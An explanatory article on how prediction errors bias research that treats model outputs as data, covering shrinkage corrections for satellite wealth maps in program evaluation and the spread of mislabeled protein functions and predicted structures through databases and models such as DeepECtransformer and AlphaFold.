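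Ratledge and colleagues estimated that grid access raised the asset wealth of rural villages by 0.17 standard deviations. This more than doubled the villages' growth in wealth over the study period, so areas without the grid must have gained less than 0.17 standard deviations.

An ordinary wealth model would tend to understate such an effect, because its predictions are too high for poor villages and too low for rich ones. Ratledge and colleagues therefore changed what the model minimizes during training. They sorted the training villages into five equal groups by true wealth and added a penalty for the group with the worst average error:

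training loss = mean squared error + λ × (largest squared average error of any group)

The weight λ sets how much overall accuracy the model gives up to reduce errors at the extremes. When Pettersson and colleagues trained a model this way on African survey data, its predictions rose by 0.99 points for each point of true wealth, close to the ideal of 1. But its R-squared was 0.67 to 0.70, compared with 0.74 to 0.76 for an ordinary model.

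### One map for many studies

Pettersson and colleagues wanted a single wealth map that many research teams could use without retraining the model or collecting new data. They used about 69,000 clusters (villages or neighborhoods) surveyed in 30 African countries between 2009 and 2020. Each satellite image covered a square 6.72 kilometers wide.

The ordinary model had an R-squared of about 0.75, but its predictions rose by only 0.79 points for each additional point of true wealth. If a program raises average wealth by 5 points, the predictions will therefore rise by only about 4. Pettersson and colleagues warn that a true effect of 5% could look like 2% or 3%, but that would require a slope of about 0.4 to 0.6 instead of 0.79.

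Their simpler remedy is *linear calibration*. On surveyed villages kept out of training, they fit a straight line,

prediction = k × true wealth + m

and then reverse it:

corrected wealth = (prediction − m)/k

With a k of 0.79, an apparent effect of 3.95 points becomes 5 again.

A single straight line may be too crude if shrinkage varies with wealth. For example, predictions might cluster around a typical rural level and a typical urban level, with each village pulled toward the nearer one. The *Tweedie correction* tries to reverse this. It uses the *density* of the predictions, a smooth curve showing how common each predicted value is:

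corrected wealth = prediction − σ² × (slope of the log density at that prediction)

Here σ² is the variance of the prediction errors. The correction lowers predictions to the left of a peak, where the density is rising, and raises them to the right, where it is falling. This spreads the predictions out, away from the peak.

### The sign of the correction

In the September 2025 version of the paper, Pettersson and colleagues added this term instead of subtracting it. To see what difference the sign makes, suppose the predictions follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance γ². The slope of the log density at a prediction ŷ is then −(ŷ − μ)/γ², and the two formulas give

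adding: μ + (1 − σ²/γ²) × (ŷ − μ)

subtracting: μ + (1 + σ²/γ²) × (ŷ − μ)

For an ideal model with an R-squared of 0.75, σ²/γ² is 1/3. If the average prediction is 30, adding the term moves a village's prediction from 60 to 50, which makes the shrinkage worse. Subtracting it moves the prediction to 70. This stretches differences from the average by a factor of 4/3, which undoes shrinkage by a factor of 0.75. When predictions follow a bell curve, the Tweedie correction is therefore another linear calibration.

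The September formula also divided by k, which could have reversed the shrinkage, but the paper set k to 1 in all its tests. The formula used separate densities for villages with and without the program. The slope of a log density averages to zero over the values the density describes, so the slope term would have left each group's average, and thus the estimated effect, unchanged.

The latest version, revised in December 2025, subtracts the term. According to its appendix, the earlier error model, with k set to 1, cannot represent shrinkage, because predictions that equal the truth plus noise vary more than the truth. In the new model, the truth equals the prediction plus noise (Berkson error). The main results are the same in both versions, so the software was probably already subtracting the term.

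The corrected values are meant for comparing groups. For single villages, an ideal model's original predictions are already right on average, so a charity looking for the poorest villages should use those.

### A simulation and a comparison of aid projects

Pettersson and colleagues first tested the corrections on simulated programs with 51 known effects between −2 and 2. The slope in the table is how much the estimated effect changes when the true effect increases by 1, so it should be 1. Prediction-powered inference (PPI) used true outcomes for 10% of the units.

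| Method | Slope | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.535 | 0.48 |
| Ratledge and colleagues' training loss | 0.641 | 0.37 |
| PPI | 0.985 | 0.19 |
| Linear calibration | 1.008 | 0.05 |
| Tweedie correction | 0.995 | 0.04 |

Both new corrections worked almost perfectly, but in a simulation whose design favored them. A random neural network generated each artificial image from the true outcome alone, so the aid program could affect the image only through that outcome. The calibration data also came from a population just like the one under study.

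The second test used real aid projects funded by the World Bank or the Chinese government. For each of 29 combinations of funder and sector, such as Chinese health projects, the researchers compared wealth between surveyed villages in districts that had a project and villages elsewhere. They calculated each difference twice, once from surveyed wealth and once from predicted wealth.

| Method | Slope | Average error, in index points |
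|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.96 | 0.69 |
| PPI, with 10% of villages surveyed | 0.98 | 0.73 |
| Linear calibration | 1.22 | About 3 |
| Tweedie correction | 1.00 | 0.57 |

The Tweedie correction brought the estimate closer to the survey result in 20 of the 29 comparisons. The gain was small because the uncorrected predictions were already close. When the researchers shuffled 30% of the wealth values used for training and calibration, the uncorrected slope fell to 0.64, while the Tweedie slope stayed near 1, at 1.05.

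Linear calibration made the estimates much worse. Differences had shrunk by only 4%, but calibration divided them by about 0.79, which made them about 22% too large (0.96/0.79 ≈ 1.22). The differences probably shrank so little because images show differences between regions better than differences between neighboring villages. A poor neighborhood in a rich city may look prosperous from above, so its predicted wealth is too high, which partly offsets the shrinkage in a regional comparison.

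The Tweedie correction avoided this only because of how the researchers estimated σ². In theory, σ² should be the error variance on new villages, but using that value led to overcorrection after long training. They instead recommend the error variance on the training villages, which is smaller because the model has partly memorized them. This worked for the aid projects, but the theory doesn't explain why it should work elsewhere.

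PPI did poorly when there were few new surveys. Chinese population projects, for example, covered only 60 surveyed villages, so a 10% sample would contain about six. As the share of surveyed villages grew, PPI's error fell below that of the Tweedie correction. New surveys help PPI reduce error from any source, whereas the Tweedie correction addresses only shrinkage.

None of these comparisons shows what aid achieved. In the surveys, villages near Chinese health projects scored 19.7 points higher on a 100-point wealth index than villages elsewhere. A gap this large probably reflects where the projects were located more than what they did. The test therefore shows that the map can reproduce differences between places. Detecting a change that a program causes is harder, because a village that has just become richer may not look like one that has been rich for decades.

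### A program that pays for metal roofs

Suppose an aid program replaces thatched roofs with metal ones. In the training surveys, villages with metal roofs were wealthier in many other ways, so the model learned to predict high wealth for them. After the program, the model will predict that the villages have become much wealthier, even if their residents gained little besides the new roofs.

To include this in the calibration line, let c be the change in the prediction that the program causes without changing wealth:

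predicted effect = k × true effect + c

corrected effect = true effect + c/k

If the true effect is 1 point, c is 4 and k is 0.79, the predicted effect is 4.8 points and linear calibration raises it to 6.1. The correction moves the estimate further from the truth because it treats the entire predicted change as an underestimate of a real change in wealth.

Satellite estimates could also miss a real benefit. Families might spend a cash grant on food and school fees, which don't show in an image. The predicted effect would then be near zero, and dividing it by 0.79 would leave it near zero. Electricity raises a problem similar to the one with roofs, because a model that uses night-time lights would count a new connection as wealth before anyone had become richer.

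Pettersson and colleagues state that, among villages with the same true wealth, the predictions must be unrelated to the program. The calibration surveys can't test this assumption if none of the surveyed villages took part in the program. As in the seed trial, PPI does not need this assumption if researchers survey a random sample of villages both with and without the program.

### Using measurements from elsewhere

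Evaluators without such surveys can still state their assumptions exactly and partly test them. Rambachan, Singh and Viviano (2024), in *Program Evaluation with Remotely Sensed Outcomes*, combine an experiment that has images but no measured outcomes with a separate set of places that have both. Their method assumes that places with the same outcome look alike in both datasets, apart from chance, and that the program changes the images only by changing the outcome.

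For example, suppose that in every region, 80% of villages that are not poor have metal roofs, compared with 20% of poor villages. In the region with surveys, half of the villages are poor, so 20% of those with metal roofs are poor. In the program's region, 90% of villages are poor, so 69% of those with metal roofs are poor. A model trained in the first region would therefore be wrong in the second, even though poor and non-poor villages are each as likely to have metal roofs in both regions.

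Now suppose the program randomly selects villages and lowers their poverty rate from 90% to 80%, without paying for roofs. The share of these villages with metal roofs rises from 26% to 32%. Rambachan and colleagues divide the change caused by the program by the difference between villages that are poor and those that are not:

effect on poverty = (32% − 26%) / (20% − 80%) = −10 percentage points

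The usual method, which trains a model in the first region and compares its predictions in the second, would show a reduction of only 3.6 points. Rambachan and colleagues found that half of the papers with satellite-based or similar outcomes in leading economics journals from 2015 to 2024 used this method.

With a yes-or-no outcome, linear calibration gives the same answer as their formula if both use the same predictions. Their framework adds a way to look for violations of its assumptions. If the assumptions hold, any image feature related to the outcome should give the same estimated effect, apart from chance. In the metal-roof program, an estimate based on roofs would show a large fall in poverty, while one based on roads might show almost none. That disagreement would be evidence of a violation, but the test can miss violations when a program distorts every visible feature to a similar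 degree.

Rambachan and colleagues tried their method on an experiment in the Indian state of Andhra Pradesh, where the government introduced payments using biometric identity cards. They hid the poverty measurements for 155 of 291 subdistricts and used satellite data there instead. They could not use PPI because the 136 subdistricts that still had poverty measurements were all untreated. Their estimates had the same sign as those from the full data and were similar in size. The intervals ranged from about equally wide to 31% wider, depending on the measure of poverty.

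This result is encouraging, although part of the agreement comes from the 136 subdistricts that both analyses share. Payment cards are also unlikely to change the landscape directly, but a check using the hidden data found slight evidence against this assumption for one of the three poverty measures.

In another experiment, in Punjab, researchers offered farmers money not to burn crop residue. By the new method's estimate, the usual method understates the effect by 47%. No one measured burning in a way that would provide a benchmark, so this figure depends on the new method's assumptions.

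Researchers who suspect that the program directly affects the images can calculate how large that effect would have to be to overturn their conclusion. They can also survey some villages that received the program elsewhere, even if those villages weren't chosen at random. If the program provides metal roofs, for example, they could survey villages from an earlier round to learn how wealth relates to appearance once everyone has a new roof. The method then allows for a direct effect on the images, provided that the surveyed villages look like study villages with the same wealth and program status.

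## What happens when predictions are built on other predictions?

An evaluator who downloads a satellite map of wealth knows that it consists of predictions, but that knowledge is easily lost once predictions enter a general scientific database. For example, one team's model predicts a protein's function, and the database stores the prediction in the same field as functions established by experiment. When a second team trains a new model on that field, the new model learns the old one's mistakes as if they were facts, and its own predictions may go back into the database.

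### Three steps, each 90% correct

Suppose one model predicts a protein's structure, a second uses the structure to predict which chemical reaction the protein carries out, and a third uses the reaction to predict whether a drug that blocks the protein would kill a bacterium. Each step is correct 90% of the time, and the final answer is right only if all three steps are. If the errors are independent, the final answer is right about 73% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). The developers of the third model could still truthfully report 90% accuracy if they tested it on proteins with known reactions.

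The models' errors often overlap, because some proteins are difficult for every model. In the extreme case, all three steps fail on the same 10% of proteins and the chain is still 90% correct. Shared errors reduce the chain's overall accuracy less than independent errors would, but they are harder to find, because researchers often check a prediction by comparing it with another model's.

Suppose two models each answer a yes-or-no question about proteins correctly 90% of the time. If their errors are independent, both are right in 81% of cases and both are wrong in 1%, so when they agree, they are right about 99% of the time. If the second model has learned to copy the first, they always agree but are right only 90% of the time. If it copies the first on half of the proteins and its errors on the rest are independent, the two agree on 91% of proteins and are wrong on about 6% of those. A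 researcher who assumed full independence would expect an error rate of about 1.2%, a fifth of the true figure.

### How databases copy protein functions

Most proteins in public databases have a listed function only because a similar protein has one. UniProt, the most widely used database of protein functions, has two parts: Swiss-Prot, which curators check by hand, and TrEMBL, which software annotates. *Microenvironment awareness pragmatic analysis for generative enzyme function reasoning* reports that UniProt has over 253 million sequences, less than 0.3% of them manually reviewed.

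When a laboratory sequences a new genome, software compares each protein with those already in the database and copies the function listed for a close match. This often fails for *paralogs*, proteins whose genes arose from the duplication of a single gene, because one can take on a new task while its sequence still resembles the other's. The software also copies functions that were themselves copied. It may assign protein A's function to B and later copy it from B to C, although C may have little in common with A, the only one of the three that anyone has tested.

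*Annotation Error in Public Databases* (Schnoes, Brown and colleagues, 2009) examined how often the labels are wrong in 37 well-studied families of enzymes, the proteins that speed up chemical reactions. The families belong to six *superfamilies*, groups of related enzymes that carry out different reactions. The team took 7,255 sequences that four databases had assigned to these families and checked whether each one matched the family's typical sequence and had the amino acids its assigned function requires.

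Swiss-Prot had error rates close to 0% for most families. In the other three databases, including TrEMBL, the average error rate ranged from 5% to 63% depending on the superfamily. For 10 of the 37 families, more than 80% of the labels in at least one database were wrong. In GenBank NR, a large archive of sequences, the error rate rose from almost zero for labels deposited in 1993 to about 40% for those deposited in 2005.

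Copying probably explains part of the increase. For example, the archive listed one protein as a mandelate racemase, although its sequence fits a different enzyme. Eleven very similar proteins had the same wrong label. About 85% of the errors were *overpredictions*, labels more specific than the evidence supports. For instance, the database might name one particular reaction for a sequence when the evidence showed only that it belonged to a superfamily.

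Some labels lost a qualification when databases copied them. "Mandelate racemase/muconate lactonizing enzyme" names a protein domain that many enzymes share. Databases copied the name without the information that it referred to a domain, so it seems to describe a single enzyme that carries out both reactions. According to Schnoes and colleagues, the superfamily contains no such enzyme.

Wrong labels are rarely corrected. When the team later looked up a random sample of 111 wrong labels in the archive, 107 had not changed. Only the scientists who submitted a sequence can change its label there. Because most labels do not record where they came from, a correction at the source does not reach the copies.

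These error rates seem reliable for the families in the study. Other laboratories later tested 27 of the proteins, and the team's method had classified 26 of them correctly. But superfamilies whose members catalyze several different reactions are unusually hard to annotate, so the rates do not apply to proteins in general.

Later evidence is narrower. *Experimental and computational investigation of enzyme functional annotations uncovers misannotation* reports laboratory tests from 2021 on 122 proteins from a single, little-studied enzyme class. From these tests and sequence comparisons, the researchers inferred that at least 78% of the class may be mislabeled. They also called the 2009 survey the most comprehensive so far, although its data date from 2005. The overall error rate in today's databases is therefore unknown, but in some families most labels may be wrong.

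### The enzyme predictions of 2023

*Functional annotation of enzyme-encoding genes using deep learning with transformer layers* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2023) introduced DeepECtransformer, a neural network that predicts an enzyme's *EC number* from its sequence. An EC number is a four-part code for a reaction. The first part gives the general type of reaction, and the last usually identifies the exact substance the enzyme acts on.

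The team trained and tested the network on 22 million UniProt sequences. Swiss-Prot had only 226,325 enzymes at the time, so about 99% of the labels came from TrEMBL. In a test on sequences held back from training, 97% of the predicted EC numbers matched the database. But the team had split the data at random, so a wrong function that software had copied to many similar proteins could appear in both the training and the test data. If the network repeated that mistake, its prediction would be counted as correct.

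Next, the team applied the model to 1,569 poorly understood proteins of the bacterium *E. coli* and obtained predictions for 464. They chose three of these proteins to test in the laboratory, and all three showed the predicted activity.

One of the three was YciO, which the model had given the function of its paralog TsaC. *Deep learning gets the glory, deep fact checking gets ignored* (Thomas, 2025) recounts that the microbiologist Valérie de Crécy-Lagard had studied YciO more than a decade earlier and knew the prediction was wrong. *E. coli* cannot live without TsaC, even when it makes extra YciO.

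This led to a wider check, in which de Crécy-Lagard, Dias and colleagues compared 453 of the predictions one by one with published experiments and several databases (*Limitations of current machine learning models in predicting enzymatic functions*, 2025).

| Verdict | Predictions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, but already in UniProt | 136 | 30% |
| Correct, but less precise than UniProt | 27 | 6% |
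| Correct and not in UniProt | 3 | 1% |
| Uncertain | 42 | 9% |
| Contradicted by published evidence | 119 | 26% |
| Implausible repeats of the same function | 126 | 28% |

Of the predictions, 37% were correct and 54% were probably wrong. Most of the correct ones were already known. UniProt listed exactly the predicted EC number for 121 proteins, and 87% of these entries already had it in the UniProt version that the training data came from.

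General knowledge of biology was enough to rule out some predictions. The model identified one protein as an enzyme that makes mycothiol, a substance *E. coli* does not produce. It gave another protein the function of the enzyme QueD, but mutants without QueD lack that activity, so no other protein can be supplying it. It also labeled 12 proteins as histidine kinases, a common type of signaling enzyme. None of them resembles a histidine kinase, and experiments had already shown that eight have other functions. When a sequence contains no useful clue, a model may default to labels that are frequent in its training data.

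The 54% includes the repeats, which the reviewers rejected mostly because the proteins belong to the wrong families. Counting only predictions that published evidence contradicts would give 26%. Neither figure applies to ordinary enzymes, because the predictions were for proteins whose functions other methods had failed to establish. The model can predict only functions it was trained on, so it cannot identify a new one.

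The laboratory tests missed the problem partly because there were only three, and a method that is right half the time would pass all three one time in eight. The tests also measured what a purified protein can do in a test tube, which may not be its job in the cell. YciO carried out the predicted reaction faster than the published rate for the equivalent enzyme from another bacterium, but de Crécy-Lagard and colleagues found it about 20,000 times slower than TsaC from *E. coli* itself. Of the other two proteins, they accepted the prediction for YgfF but considered the one for YjdM uncertain, because earlier experiments and the neighboring genes do not support it.

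Kim and colleagues do not appear to have published a reply. *Enzyme functional classification using artificial intelligence* (2025), a review by Kim, Ji and colleagues from the same group, presents the model and its test scores without discussing the criticism, though it was probably finished before the re-examination appeared in a journal. The review does list the scarcity of data on less-studied enzymes as a limitation, and it reports how seven other tools performed on Price-149, a separate test set of 149 enzymes. The best of them had an F1 score, which accounts for both wrong and missed predictions, of 0.61 out of 1, while DeepECtransformer had scored 0.96 on its own test data.

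Kim and colleagues wrote that experiments must confirm the model's predictions, but KAIST, the team's university in South Korea, announced that the model had been used to "discover 464 enzymes". The team also ran the model on 128 million sequences from 70,600 genomes and offered the results as a resource for other researchers.

Predictions can also help correct a database. DeepECtransformer's predictions differed from Swiss-Prot's entries for 26,140 proteins. One was an algal enzyme listed as a lactate dehydrogenase, and the team showed by experiment that it is a malate dehydrogenase, as the model had predicted. Differences between a model's predictions and the database it learned from can therefore show curators which entries to check, although agreement between the two is much weaker evidence.

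### Training on predicted structures

Developers sometimes train models on predictions deliberately, and this can improve accuracy. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* describes how AlphaFold 2 learned partly from its own output, a method called *self-distillation*:

1. Train a first model on measured structures from the Protein Data Bank (PDB).
2. Use it to predict structures for 355,993 other sequences.
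3. Keep only the high-confidence predictions.
4. Train a new model from scratch, drawing 75% of the examples from these predictions and 25% from the PDB.

The new model was considerably more accurate. It could learn from the old model because it had a harder task. The old model predicted structures from full alignments of related sequences, while the new one had to predict the same structures from only parts of those alignments. The developers could trust the gain because they tested the new model's predictions against measured structures.

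Predicted structures now far outnumber measured ones in some training sets. *SimpleFold* (2025) describes models trained on about 160,000 measured structures and nearly 2 million predicted ones. *SeedFold* (2025) used a training set of 26.5 million structures, over 99% of them predicted. The developers computed most of these predictions with AlphaFold 2's published parameters. If a model trained this way predicts the same structure as AlphaFold, the match is weak evidence that either prediction is correct.

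*Predicting Structural Susceptibility of Proteins to Proteolytic Processing* describes a model that predicts where enzymes will cut a protein. This model also became more accurate when the researchers added AlphaFold structures to its training data.

The clearest evidence of inherited errors comes from *inverse folding*, the task of predicting which amino acid sequence would fold into a given protein backbone. Protein designers use inverse folding models to find sequences for new shapes. Tan, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaFold Database Debiasing for Robust Inverse Folding*, collected about 20,000 proteins that had both a measured structure and an AlphaFold prediction with a confidence score (pLDDT) above 70. The two backbones differed by only about 0.2 Å on average. The team trained each of five models once on the measured structures and once on the predicted ones, then tested both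 versions on other measured structures. The table shows the share of amino acids the models predicted correctly, with the last column giving the result after a correction to the predicted structures.

| Model | Trained on measured structures | Trained on predicted structures | Trained on corrected predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| StructGNN | 33% | 26% | 30% |
| GraphTrans | 33% | 27% | 31% |
| GVP | 35% | 24% | 31% |
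| ProteinMPNN | 42% | 26% | 35% |
| PiFold | 44% | 18% | 35% |

PiFold was the best model when trained on measured structures and the worst when trained on predicted ones. The bond lengths and angles in AlphaFold's predictions vary less than those in measured structures, much as other predictions vary less than the true values. The stronger models probably learned regularities that exist only in AlphaFold's output. Their error on predicted structures fell normally during training, so the problem appeared only when they were tested on measured structures.

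To make the correction, Tan and colleagues trained another network to repair measured backbones that they had deliberately damaged, then ran AlphaFold's structures through it. This recovered between 55% and 68% of the lost accuracy, depending on the model, but the repair network had to be trained on measured structures.

These results are consistent with AlphaFold's success with self-distillation, because Tan and colleagues replaced all the measured structures with predictions, whereas AlphaFold's developers kept the measured structures and added predictions for new proteins. Some of the extra variation in measured structures may also be experimental noise, and training on that noise helps a model that is tested on measured structures. The loss could be smaller for a designer who works only with computed backbones.

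### What a confidence filter can and cannot catch

Most developers who train models on predictions first discard those with low confidence. Suppose a model makes 1,000 predictions, of which 200 are wrong, and a confidence cutoff keeps 90% of the correct ones and 20% of the wrong ones. That leaves 720 correct and 40 wrong, so the error rate falls from 20% to about 5%.

The 40 remaining errors all have high confidence scores. A new model trained on them may repeat them with equally high scores, in which case the same filter would not remove them. Terwilliger and colleagues found such errors even among AlphaFold's highest-scoring regions. Some models' confidence scores are less reliable than AlphaFold's. DeepECtransformer gave its wrong prediction for YciO a score of 0.91 and its correct prediction for YgfF a score of 0.63, so a cutoff of 0.8 would have kept the wrong prediction and discarded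 the correct one.

A filter also cannot remove an error that all the predictions share. The structures that caused errors in the inverse-folding models had passed a pLDDT cutoff, but their geometry was too regular throughout.

Strict filters also change which cases remain. *NeoaPred*, which presented a model for designing cancer vaccines, predicted 48,930 complexes of immune proteins with short peptides and kept the 7,860 (16%) with a pLDDT confidence score of at least 92. In the paper's data, pLDDT had a correlation of 0.72 with true local accuracy, so the filter probably removed many poor structures. But a model tends to be most confident about cases that resemble its training data, so the structures that remain may add little new information.

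Researchers can also check which residues influenced a prediction. When De Crécy-Lagard and colleagues did this for DeepECtransformer, a few residues, often at the site of the reaction, usually stood out in correct predictions, but hardly any did in incorrect ones. This check might help to identify guesses, but it is less likely to distinguish paralogs such as YciO and TsaC, which share most of the residues at that site.

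### Labels that keep predictions and measurements apart

A database can attach an *evidence code* to each function it lists. In the Gene Ontology, a standard vocabulary for gene functions that UniProt also uses, the code IDA ("Inferred from Direct Assay") marks functions tested in a laboratory. Software can read these codes, so a researcher can select only the tested functions. Words such as "putative" or "likely" are less useful because, as Schnoes and colleagues point out, nobody has defined them precisely.

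Structure databases have similar labels. The RCSB PDB website offers over a million computed models alongside the experimental structures and labels the models as computed. AlphaFold's files include a confidence score, pLDDT, for every residue, but they store it in the column that crystallographers use for the B-factor, a measure of how blurred an atom's position is. Because a high B-factor indicates uncertainty and a high pLDDT indicates confidence, a program that reads pLDDT values as B-factors will treat AlphaFold's most reliable regions as its least reliable.

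There is little evidence on how often researchers take these labels into account. The developers of AlphaFold, the developers of NeoaPred and the inverse-folding team all filtered structures by confidence. Kim and colleagues did not select sequences by type of evidence, though they removed those that were too long, were redundant or had incomplete EC numbers. These are single cases, and a survey of published studies would be needed to show which practice is typical.

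Ignoring evidence codes makes far more training data available. If Kim and colleagues had used only Swiss-Prot, they would have lost about 99% of their training data and had too few examples of many rare enzymes. They could have kept the large training set and tested the model only on enzymes whose functions other scientists had established by experiment. Repeating copied mistakes would not raise a model's score on such a test, as long as the test enzymes were not close relatives of those in the training data.

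Developers can also check a random sample of the model's predictions with new measurements. If reviewers had checked 50 random *E. coli* predictions and found 37% correct, the 95% interval would have extended about 13 percentage points to either side, which would have been enough to show that the 97% from the original test did not apply to these proteins.
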